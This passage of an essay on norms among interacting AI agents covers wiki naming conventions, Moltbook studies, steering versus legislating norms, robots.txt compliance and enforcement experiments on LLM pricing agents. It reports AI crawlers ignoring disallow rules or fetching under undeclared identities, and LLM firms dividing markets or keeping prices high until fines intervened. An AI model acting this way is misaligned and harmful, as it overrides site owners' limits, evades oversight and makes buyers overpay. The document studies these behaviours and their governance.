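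The analysis covers 1,201 accounts that wrote on pages about the test. An account was typically active for about two hours. No agent remembered anything after its sandbox closed, so anything one group of agents passed to the next went through the wiki.

The agents had to invent usernames, and they built them from a small stock of parts, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The names contained 4,128 parts in total but only 256 different ones. "Open" appeared in 432 names and "Agent" in 295. If six of the latest thirty names contained "Scout", about one in five newcomers used it too. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which each newcomer copies a part from a recent name 93% of the time and invents one otherwise. No part has any advantage in this model, but a few still become very common. The most common appeared in 477 simulated names, close to the 432 real names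 that contained "Open".

The researchers also tracked 17 choices between two wordings, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question. Here too, the form an agent first used depended mainly on what was already on the page. When the page and the wiki's recent edits favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Wording became fairly consistent within each page but differed between pages.

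The rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to the data differs from the naming game, although the outcome looks similar, with local conventions in place of a global one. If a share ρ of the examples on a page use form A, the next agent writes A with probability a + (1 − a − b)ρ, where a is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and b is the chance of writing B when it shows only A. For names coined on the wiki, a and b added up to 0.09, so agents mostly copied what they saw.

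A straight-line rule like this has no tipping point. The share of A tends to fall when it is above a/(a + b) and rise when it is below, so every page would drift towards the same mixture given enough time. Pages differed because early writers had a large influence and most pages were active for only about an hour. The differences are therefore not evidence of several equilibria.

It is also doubtful that the agents held one another to the conventions. A note in unusual wording might be less useful to its readers, but its writer had usually left before they could respond. Agents could also use the wiki's answers without contributing any. The evidence suggests that agents copied the conventions, and copying can spread a convention quickly but gives no agent a reason to keep to it.

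Agents may communicate more readily as models improve. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), groups of five agents worked on tasks with a message board available. The researchers told the agents that the board existed, but did not mention other agents or ask them to post. OpenAI's Luna posted nothing, while the company's stronger models Terra, Sol and Astra averaged about 7, 28 and 35 messages per run. Ability was not the only factor, since a model called Argon sent about 29 messages and another called Fable about 5, although Argon did only slightly better than Fable alone on the tasks.

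### Warnings, votes and famous posts on Moltbook

Agents on the wiki had little opportunity to reward or criticise one another. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, they can vote and reply, so social maintenance of norms is at least possible. Studies of the site's first weeks are hard to reconcile. Manik and Wang (*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, 2026) found agents warning one another about risky instructions. Li, Li and Zhou (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026) found that agents barely influenced one another. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Form Without Function*, 2026) concluded that the site has the features of a social network but little social life. Ning Li (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026) argued that people were behind most of its famous posts.

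| Study | Data | Measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents | Keywords in posts and replies | 18.4% of posts contain instructions, and these draw a larger share of warnings |
| Li and colleagues | 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments, up to 8 February | Changes in an agent's posts after it receives votes or comments on another post | No change beyond chance |
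| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days | Replies, votes and reactions to changes in the site's instructions | 91.4% of authors never comment in their own threads, but some changes in instructions have large effects |
| Ning Li | 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over 14 days | Regularity of the gaps between an author's posts | Of 9,838 authors, 15.3% look autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced |

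The warnings are the most norm-like behaviour in these studies, but Manik and Wang identified them with simple word lists. A post counted as an instruction if it contained a word such as "run" or "should", and a reply counted as norm enforcement if it contained one such as "unsafe" or "risky". A harmless post about running a program could therefore count as an instruction. They also had no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction, and they did not examine whether a warning changed what its target did next. Developers train models to caution people about risky actions, so the warnings may be an emulated regularity, with agents simply doing on Moltbook what they would do anywhere.

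Li and colleagues came closer to testing social maintenance. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and compared the best-rated and worst-rated posts in each group. If agents responded to votes, their next ten posts should have become more like the best-rated ones. The posts did not do so in meaning or phrasing, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the votes. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on an agent's later posts.

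This is good evidence that votes did not shape what agents wrote about in the site's first twelve days. It does not rule out a norm about conduct, such as not publishing passwords, because an agent could follow such a norm without changing its usual topics or style. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists a contrary finding from earlier research, a shift towards upvoted patterns. But Li and colleagues' comparison with shuffled votes is stronger evidence than this summary.

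Agents also had few votes to respond to. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and that 6.7 million comments drew only 1,084 downvotes. They attribute this to how agents use the site. Most run on OpenClaw, a program that prompts an agent at intervals to work through a checklist from Moltbook's server. The checklist included commenting but not upvoting, and agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts.

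When the site changed its firm rules, behaviour often changed at once. On 8 February it capped new agents' activity, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum on 14 February, the number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posting dropped too. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, but they suggest that Moltbook's instructions explain many of its regularities better than the agents' reactions to one another do. Under the test of social maintenance, such regularities count as environmental scaffolding.

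Some of the behaviour may have come from people rather than agents. Ning Li reasoned that an agent on a fixed schedule posts at regular intervals, and that a person who prompts it makes the intervals irregular. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 counted as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Three famous themes began with authors who posted irregularly: claims of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and cryptocurrency promotion. Hostility to humans began with an author in the middle range, but the share of posts expressing it fell sevenfold after a 44-hour shutdown. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions. The evidence on talk of secret languages was mixed.

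Irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study, and took the agents' rapid bursts of posts as a sign of automated scripts. They also report that Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during Li's study period. An agent that posted at every check, for five days under each schedule, would score 1.24 and count as human-influenced even if no human was involved.

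*The Moltbook Illusion* also contradicts itself about the restart after the shutdown. It says that autonomous agents returned late because their owners had to reconnect them, but also that they returned first because they needed no reconnecting. An investigation by the news site 404 Media, which Li cites, provides better evidence. It found that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent. This makes it quite plausible that people wrote the famous posts, but does not show how common this was.

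Agents also talk about how others ought to behave. The Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* describes an agent named Eudaemon that campaigned against automatic upvoting by other agents. Posts seemed to have only one or two upvotes each, however, so the automatic upvoting may not have been happening. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared spontaneous talk about absent third parties in human and AI-agent communities. Once an early reply agreed with a judgement of someone, agents tended not to challenge it, while people more often remained open to disagreement. Gossip like this could maintain a norm if it affected how agents treated whoever was being discussed, but we can't conclude that it does without evidence of that effect.

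The naming game and Moltbook differ in what an agent sees before it acts. In the game, every prompt contains the partner's past choices, the resulting points and an instruction to earn more. Moltbook's agents have no such goal, and their checklist did not make votes matter to them. Li and colleagues list Moltbook among sites whose agents have their own memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe its agents as having no lasting memory between sessions. Without lasting memory, agents cannot respond to how others treated them in earlier sessions.

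## How steering a norm differs from legislating it

A state, a platform or a developer legislates a norm by declaring a rule with authority and attaching duties or penalties to it. Moltbook's operators did this when they capped what new agents could do, which changed agents' behaviour almost at once. Steering instead means changing the conditions under which agents interact, so that they settle on a chosen norm and keep following it.

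Steering and legislating can give agents the same incentives. In the A/B game, honesty (A) is the better choice once the honest share of the population, p, exceeds two thirds. Suppose p is only one half. If a steerer pays honest agents a bonus of s per deal, they average 4p + s, while agents that withhold information average 2 + p. Honesty is then better when p > (2 − s)/3, so any bonus above 0.5 makes agents start switching to it. A legislator could instead fine agents that withhold. If the expected fine (its size times the chance of detection) is f, withholding averages 2 + p − f and the threshold becomes (2 − f)/3. An agent that considers only its payoffs would respond the same way to a bonus and to an equal expected fine.

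Once more than two thirds of the agents are honest, the steerer can stop paying and honesty will last. A small fine can also be lifted at that point. But if the fine f exceeds 2, honesty is better even for an agent whose partners all withhold. The authority alone then keeps the agents honest, regardless of how they treat one another.

### Six points of comparison

| | Steering | Legislating |
|---|---|---|
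| Who writes the content | The steerer picks a target, but the agents' interactions settle the details | The author of the rule |
| What the author acts on | Conditions, such as payoffs, information or the mix of agents | Duties, meaning what agents must or must not do |
| Why agents comply | Conforming serves each agent best, given how the others behave | Penalties, deference to the authority, or an expectation that others will obey |
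| What the author must know | How the agents learn, what they have at stake and where they start | Which conduct to require and how to detect breaches |
| How the result changes later | The steerer has to move the population again | The author amends the text, though behaviour may lag |
| How it typically fails | The agents settle on a different norm, or keep one that has stopped being useful | Agents ignore the rule, evade it or follow only its wording |

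Steering can have an advantage over legislating because of who settles the details. If a rule requires an agent to disclose what its owner wants, the agent could comply by making a true statement that helps nobody. If the agent instead earns more only when disclosure leads to a better deal, it gains nothing from such a statement. But this works only as far as the payoffs reflect what the steerer cares about.

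A legislated rule is easier to reverse than a steered norm, because a platform can quickly repeal a rule. If someone had used a bonus to make honesty the norm and then found that it exposed owners' private data, cancelling the bonus would not undo the norm. Agents would stay honest without the bonus unless the share of honest agents first fell below two thirds.

### Grown order and made order

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished two kinds of order. A made order, or *taxis*, follows someone's design, as an army does. A grown order, or *cosmos*, comes from the actions of many people, none of whom intends the overall result. Language, money and markets are the usual examples. Hayek similarly distinguished *nomos*, the law that grows out of people's dealings with one another, from *thesis*, or legislation, which he thought should mainly be used to run the government's own services.

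Legislating belongs with made order, but steering does not fit either category neatly. Someone deliberately sets up the conditions for a norm to grow, without anyone designing it in detail. Hayek left room for this in a 1974 lecture, where he urged policymakers to cultivate growth by providing a suitable environment, as a gardener does for plants. But steering agents towards honest disclosure means aiming at a particular result, and Hayek was wary of that, partly because he doubted that any central planner could know enough.

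Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, offers a more practical division in *Shaping new norms for AI* (2024), which separates norms that formal authorities impose, norms that informal institutions promote, and norms that emerge spontaneously. The paper is about how people should use AI, such as whether researchers should disclose help from ChatGPT, and not about how AI agents treat one another.

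Governments can enforce their rules, but they may misjudge a new technology badly. A British act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, and it stayed in force for 31 years. Journals and universities act faster, but only within their own remit. They also copy one another, so a standard may come from whoever moved first or has the most prestige. Spontaneous norms can take over suddenly, as in the naming game, and Baronchelli warns that the norm that prevails need not be the best one.

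This division applies reasonably well to AI agents if platforms and developers count as informal institutions. But it sorts norms by where they come from, and a government, a university or a company could each try to steer a norm that emerges spontaneously. One organisation can also legislate and steer at once. A platform legislates for its own agents, and if other platforms copy its rules, it also changes the starting point for agents it has no authority over.

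### Laws that work through expectations

The economist Kaushik Basu asks how any law can change behaviour, since passing one only puts words on paper. The police officers and judges who would impose the penalty could ignore those words like anyone else. Basu argues that a law changes behaviour only by leading everyone, officials included, to expect different behaviour from one another. Any outcome that a law can bring about must therefore have been a possible equilibrium before the law was passed.

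The legal scholar Richard McAdams makes a similar argument about coordination. If a bystander at a blocked junction starts directing traffic, drivers tend to follow the signals, even though the bystander cannot fine them, because each driver expects the others to follow them. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

In the A/B game, an announcement that agents should be honest would work without any fine if each agent expected more than two thirds of the others to heed it. The announcement would move the population into the other basin of attraction without changing the payoffs. A law that works this way is a form of steering through a written text. Experiments are needed to test whether a written rule changes what language models expect of one another.

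Basu's argument is weaker for software than for states. A platform can change its code so that a forbidden action fails regardless of what the agents expect, because enforcement doesn't depend on a police officer who might ignore a violation.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model enforcement without police. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can sometimes cut costs at a buyer's expense. Only a boycott by both buyers will deter the seller, and each buyer loses something by joining. Each also has a view of what counts as cheating that the other cannot work out. An institution with no power to punish can solve this problem by publicly classifying conduct as wrongful or acceptable. Each buyer then joins a boycott on the other's behalf, because staying out would signal that joint punishment had broken down, and the seller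 could then cheat them both.

A buyer will accept this loss only if the classification is likely to protect that buyer too. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law tends to be general, stable, impersonal and open to new complaints. They call such a system a legal order because an identifiable institution deliberately classifies acts as wrongful and people refrain from those acts as a result. In the model, the buyers' own reactions keep the seller honest, so a rule can be both legislated and a norm. A marketplace could work the same way if its operator published its findings about which agents had cheated and left the other agents to avoid them.

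Governments also influence norms without forbidding anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this norm management and listed education, persuasion, taxes and subsidies among its tools. But *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (1999) concludes that what governments can feasibly do is limited because the effects are hard to predict. *Laws and Norms* adds that campaigns to change people's perceptions of how their peers behave have a credibility problem. Presumably the audience knows that an authority seeking more compliance has a reason to overstate the current level. AI agents that can check such claims against their own records might discount them too.

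### Why a law far from the norm goes unenforced

Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, and both he and Louis XIV executed officers who took part. Even so, French officers fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) explains such failures this way: the authorities rarely saw a duel themselves, so they depended on reports from people who mostly accepted duelling.

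In their model, each person chooses a level of some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a random partner. The payoff is

u = −a(B − θ)² − (1 − a)(B − B′)² − ζB̄ − expected fine

B is the person's behaviour after any enforcement, θ is the person's preferred level, B′ is their partner's level and B̄ is the average among everyone else. The weight a measures how much people care about their own preference compared with matching their partner, and ζ measures the harm done by other people's behaviour. The law sets a cap, L, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and must come down to it.

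The authorities catch a breach themselves with probability η. Otherwise they learn of it only if the partner reports it, and a partner who is also breaking the law will not, because an investigation would expose both. If a share q of partners obey the law and report breaches, the chance of being caught is η + (1 − η)q. If η is 5%, a lawbreaker is caught about 90% of the time when 90% of partners obey, but less than 15% of the time when only 10% do. The same law with the same fine can therefore have one equilibrium in which everyone obeys and another in which many people don't.

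A sudden, strict law can push a society into the worse equilibrium. People who grew up under the old law could report their younger partners, but forcing a partner down to the new cap would leave the two badly mismatched, so they stay silent. Younger people anticipate this and ignore the law. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that, under certain conditions, everyone breaks such a law at first and some people go on breaking it. They also prove that smaller steps can reach the same final cap with everyone obeying throughout, because each step shifts the norm before the next one comes. The proof assumes that the authorities seldom detect breaches, that people care mostly about matching their partners, and that they look only to the previous generation. In the short article *Social norms and the enforcement of laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson's example of gradual rules changing a norm is smoking bans, which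 began in public places such as restaurants and later reached offices.

Strict laws can also make other laws harder to enforce. In an extension of the model with two laws, a person who breaks one can't safely report breaches of the other. If the law on a minor matter is very strict, many people break it, so they can't safely report breaches of the law on the serious matter.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on who detects breaches. An operator that logs every message may not need agents to report one another, so a sudden rule should then cause less trouble. Developers can also replace a whole generation of agents at once. The model fits better where agents from many developers interact and no single operator can monitor those interactions, but only if the agents have something to lose from an investigation.

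### What is left of the distinction

Legislating a norm differs from steering it because a legislated rule has a declared text. An agent can learn the rule from that text without having seen anyone follow it, and the rule's author can amend it by declaration. A steered norm consists only of what agents do and how they react to one another, so a declaration can change it only if the agents respond. Penalties don't distinguish the two, because steerers can also use them. Central enforcement doesn't either, since Hadfield and Weingast's buyers do without it.

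One way to tell whether a declaration or the surrounding conditions produce a behaviour is to withdraw the declaration and leave everything else in place. If the behaviour would still form, the conditions are responsible. Often both contribute, and in some cases the answer depends on whose behaviour is in question.

A developer who writes a code of conduct and trains a model to follow it is close to legislating for that model, because the text sets the content and training penalises departures from it. With respect to the wider group of agents, the developer is steering, because the penalties stop after release and other agents only meet a population with different habits. This steering may not work. In the A/B game, the remaining agents will come to play A if trained models that always play A make up more than two thirds of the population. If the share is smaller, agents that start out withholding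 have no reason to change.

A statute that only requires disclosure can also combine legislating with steering. If a law requires every selling agent to state whose interests it represents, it legislates disclosure. It may also be meant to steer agents toward honest representation, which pays better when buyers can avoid agents with conflicts of interest. The legislator needs to detect missing statements but not dishonest dealing.

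Setting a platform default is steering when users can easily change it, because it imposes no duty on them. The harder the default is to change, the more it resembles a rule.

A standard that nobody enforces is not legislation in this sense, even if an official body publishes it. It can still steer by giving everyone the same focal point, as long as someone reads it. Many websites now publish llms.txt, a file meant to guide language models, but according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), 97% of these files receive no requests from AI.

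Planting agents is the clearest case of steering. An operator adds a committed minority of agents that always behave in the desired way, without announcing anything. Baronchelli cites experiments with people in which a 25% minority was enough to overturn a convention. The other agents have no written rule to consult or contest, and their owners may never learn that anyone intervened, which makes it harder to hold the operator accountable.

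### Robots.txt, a voluntary rule under strain

Search engines and AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. Since 1994, website owners have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, formalised the protocol in 2022, but the protocol does not prevent crawlers from fetching those pages.

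Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, attributes the long life of robots.txt to an unwritten bargain. Sites let search engines copy their pages, and in return the search engines sent them visitors, who saw advertisements and bought subscriptions. Crawler operators that ignored the file risked being blocked by sites whose pages they needed. If that threat helped make operators comply, robots.txt was a written rule backed by a norm, although nobody seems to have tested this while the bargain lasted.

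AI changed what websites get in return for letting crawlers in. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, measures how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends back. Chowdhury reports that the ratio is about five for Google. For Anthropic it was 286,000 in January 2025, 38,000 that July, and below 2,000 by July 2026, when OpenAI's was in the high hundreds. These ratios may overstate the imbalance, because visits from apps often carry no record of where they came from, and Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers. But a crawler that collects training data sends back no visitors by design, so its operator has much less to offer in return for access.

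*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks in early 2025. After a permissive baseline, the researchers asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then to visit only one section, and finally to stay out entirely. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two restrictions. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the one-section limit, and 26% with the full ban.

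| Crawler and operator | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

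Kim and colleagues found that crawlers obeyed stricter rules less on average, but four of the AI crawlers in their table obeyed the total ban perfectly. The delay was also easier to comply with, since many crawlers already waited that long and a crawler that made only one request counted as compliant. Some apparent breaches may have come from other programs using a crawler's name. The experiment covers one site, but it has a baseline, which most figures on this subject lack.

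Later figures come mainly from TollBit, a company that sells websites a way to charge bots. TollBit (2025) found that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, it had reached 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*. A request counts as a bypass only if the site has disallowed it, so the share can rise when more sites write restrictions, even if crawlers behave as before. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed pages. That measure covers only one region and one type of bot, so it does not show that compliance has recovered.

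Part of the conflict is about whether robots.txt covers page loads that a user requests. ChatGPT-User loads a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt "may not apply" because a user initiated the action. OpenAI removed its earlier wording on ChatGPT-User's compliance in December 2025, but it says sites can still use the file to manage GPTBot, which collects training data. Perplexity takes the same view of its own user-triggered fetcher, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. Robots.txt dates from 1994 and was not written with chat assistants in mind, and it has no court or other body that could settle the question for everyone. It lacks the shared classification that Hadfield and Weingast consider essential for enforcement by the members of a group.

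The publisher Ziff Davis argued in court that OpenAI had broken an American law against circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. In a passage quoted by Goldman in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the court compared the robots.txt file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of such files. Stein refused because the change would be futile, according to the order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (2025). So evidence of an industry norm could not make the file count as a measure that controls access under this statute. Publishers may still try other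 claims, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* names breach of contract as the main alternative.

Infrastructure companies have gone further than the court. In July 2026, Cloudflare divided AI-related crawling into search, agent and training, and announced new defaults for sites that join its network from 15 September. These defaults block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise. Cloudflare treats a crawler that serves several purposes according to the most restricted one. It can also withdraw a bot's verified status for misusing content, and it then blocks the bot by default. PPC Land quotes the company as calling this a deterrent.

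Blocking a crawler removes its choice, so it doesn't create a norm among crawlers. The threat of losing verified status is different, because it affects something operators need but leaves them to decide how to behave. The default also steers site owners, who face a collective problem of their own. A study from Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher that refuses access alone loses traffic without much effect on the AI companies, whereas a default can make many sites refuse at once.

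These controls depend on the site knowing who is requesting a page. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared identities to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its crawler, as Chowdhury recounts. Chowdhury proposes that crawlers sign each request cryptographically and declare its purpose, and that sites respond with terms, a price or a refusal. A signature proves who made the declaration but not that it is true. If a company says it wants a page for search and then trains a model on it, the site can withdraw access later, but the company already has the page. Chowdhury leaves it to contracts to govern what happens to the page after that.

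## What written rules achieve among interacting agents

Robots.txt is a poor test of written rules, because no court or regulator enforces it. Anyone can read an enforced law before acting, and anyone it binds can dispute its meaning in court. Such a law can also establish whom people can sue when an agent harms them, and it can forbid an outcome from the day it takes effect. By contrast, a platform that steers its agents towards honesty has to tolerate the dishonest ones until enough of them switch. That delay may be acceptable when agents haggle over used furniture, but not when they could break into a hospital's computers.

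### Agents built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously meet them. Such an agent would serve its owner only within the law. Their main concern is the government's use of AI agents. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but an agent built only to obey would not. Lawsuits are a weak safeguard because immunity rules often protect the state and its employees.

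Older proposals of this kind had programmers translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the laws that apply, track changes to them and consult lawyers in hard cases. Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that AI alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance last.

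Developers also write codes of conduct for their own models. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Unlike a legislature, a developer can train models on the rules it writes. But those rules cover only that developer's models, and the developer can usually rewrite them without anyone else's consent.

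Agents can obey every law and still interact in ways that harm people. For example, if no law forbids it, sellers' agents can keep prices high through the threat of price wars, making buyers overpay.

### What current law covers

American lawmakers have come closest to regulating interactions between agents when those agents set prices. The main federal and Californian antitrust statutes prohibit agreements that restrain trade, but agents that only react to each other's prices may not have made an agreement. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the state's statute to cover any "common pricing algorithm". An algorithm is common if it has two or more users and uses competitor data to set prices or terms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*.

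A seller with its own agent therefore seems to fall outside the amendment. Two sellers that use the same agent may fall within it, but Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* notes that a violation also requires a conspiracy or price coercion. The amendment may therefore prohibit little that was legal before. New York's law is narrower still and covers rent-setting tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States state antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* (2025).

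Mondaq's *Pricing by algorithm statutory developments* reports that sponsors in Congress have twice introduced a Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act without success. It would ban pricing algorithms that use or were trained on nonpublic data about competitors. Agents that learn to keep prices high by watching public prices would escape that ban too.

Broader AI laws mostly place duties on companies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places them on the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, concentrate on developers and their models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval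 before a model's release.

Testing one model at a time can miss what a group will do, as the naming game showed. A regulator could test groups of agents instead, but it would have to guess which other agents a model will meet after release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could cover some harm caused by interactions between agents, if the victim can trace it to a particular model. Tracing is difficult when two agents keep a price high by reacting to each other, because neither could have done so alone.

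### Adding an "or else"

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing agents from outside, regardless of their training. They borrow a grammar of rules from Crawford and Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources. In this grammar, the statement that firms must not divide a market between them is a "norm" (here the word does not mean a pattern sustained by agents' reactions). Adding an "or else", a penalty for breaking it, makes it a "rule". Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts supply only norms in this sense, which an agent may override when it has something to gain.

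The proposed alternative is a governance graph. A public file lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the conditions for moving between them. A program called the Oracle checks public records for signs of a violation. Another program, the Controller, then changes the agent's standing and applies the penalty, but only as the file allows. Owners and regulators can inspect the file without access to the agents' inner workings, so the scheme keeps much of law's openness.

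The theory is ordinary deterrence. If an agent gains g per round by breaking the rule and has probability d of being caught and losing S, it has no reason to break the rule when dS ≥ g. Pierucci and colleagues prove that a large enough sanction makes the socially best outcome an equilibrium.

The proof does not show that agents will reach that equilibrium. In the version of the A/B game where an agent gets 5 by withholding from an honest partner, a penalty of 1.5 that always follows withholding makes general honesty stable, because the agent would then get 3.5 instead of the 4 it gets by being honest. But general withholding is stable too. Among withholders, an agent gets 0.5 after the penalty by withholding and nothing by being honest, so a population that starts out withholding would keep withholding despite the penalty.

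### The market experiment

In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a simulated market. Two agents ran competing firms and decided each round how much of two products to make. Each product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose, as in Cournot competition. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on their plans. The experiment builds on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. In that study, the firms soon divided the market, each dominating the product it made more cheaply.

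The researchers scored every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depended on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, compared with the equilibrium between competing firms. They measured concentration by squaring the two firms' market shares and adding the results, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. They ran 90 markets under each of three regimes:

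- **No governance.** The prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that someone might be monitoring.
- **Enforced institution.** The Controller could issue warnings, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and suspend a firm from the market. Each round, both agents read the two firms' standings and advice on how to recover.

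| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean score, two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean score, two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean score, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The ban made almost no difference overall. GPT-5 Mini scored worse under it, but this could be chance, because each pairing had only 15 runs per regime and scores varied widely. The institution lowered the mean score for all six pairings, including three that mixed models.

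The Controller often had to enforce the rules. It issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not switch the penalties off partway through, so we can't tell whether competition would have continued without penalties. If competition depended on the fines, the institution enforced a rule without creating a norm among the firms.

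The comparison also favours the institution in some ways. The researchers used pilot runs to choose its settings, rejecting those that failed to reduce severe collusion, whereas the ban had one fixed wording. The institution's notices contained more specific advice than the ban, such as to diversify across products. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

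The Oracle monitored specialisation and concentration, which also determined the score. The result shows that agents respond to fines on what an institution measures, but not that buyers paid less. Total profits were 16% lower than with no governance, but the fines themselves made up part of that drop.

The failed ban is also weak evidence about codes such as Anthropic's constitution, because the ban existed only in the prompt, while a developer's code can shape the model during training.

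### When a warning is enough

Bare rules had more mixed results in pricing experiments. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. On a collusion index where 0 is the competitive equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents whose instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability" averaged 0.57 without intervention. A notice that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24.

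Garra then replaced the notice with a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The index fell to 0.08, close to the competitive level. With only seven runs per condition, the ranking is tentative. The agents never learned the formula for the penalty and saw only its effect on their profits. A search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had recognised it. A penalty can therefore work without a declared rule, which makes it a form of steering. A government could hardly punish firms under a secret rule, because that would give up the openness that makes law attractive.

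The sellers' instructions mattered more than the notice. When the prompt instead encouraged exploration and mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the index averaged −0.17 without any intervention. A law against telling agents to collude would not distinguish between the two prompts, because neither tells them to.

An instruction can also work very well without explaining how to follow it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two GPT-5-mini agents that were told to value future profits charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, barely above cost. Each condition had five runs. GPT-5-mini also charged 29% less when it was told to care only about immediate profit, so other prompts can produce the same extreme price.

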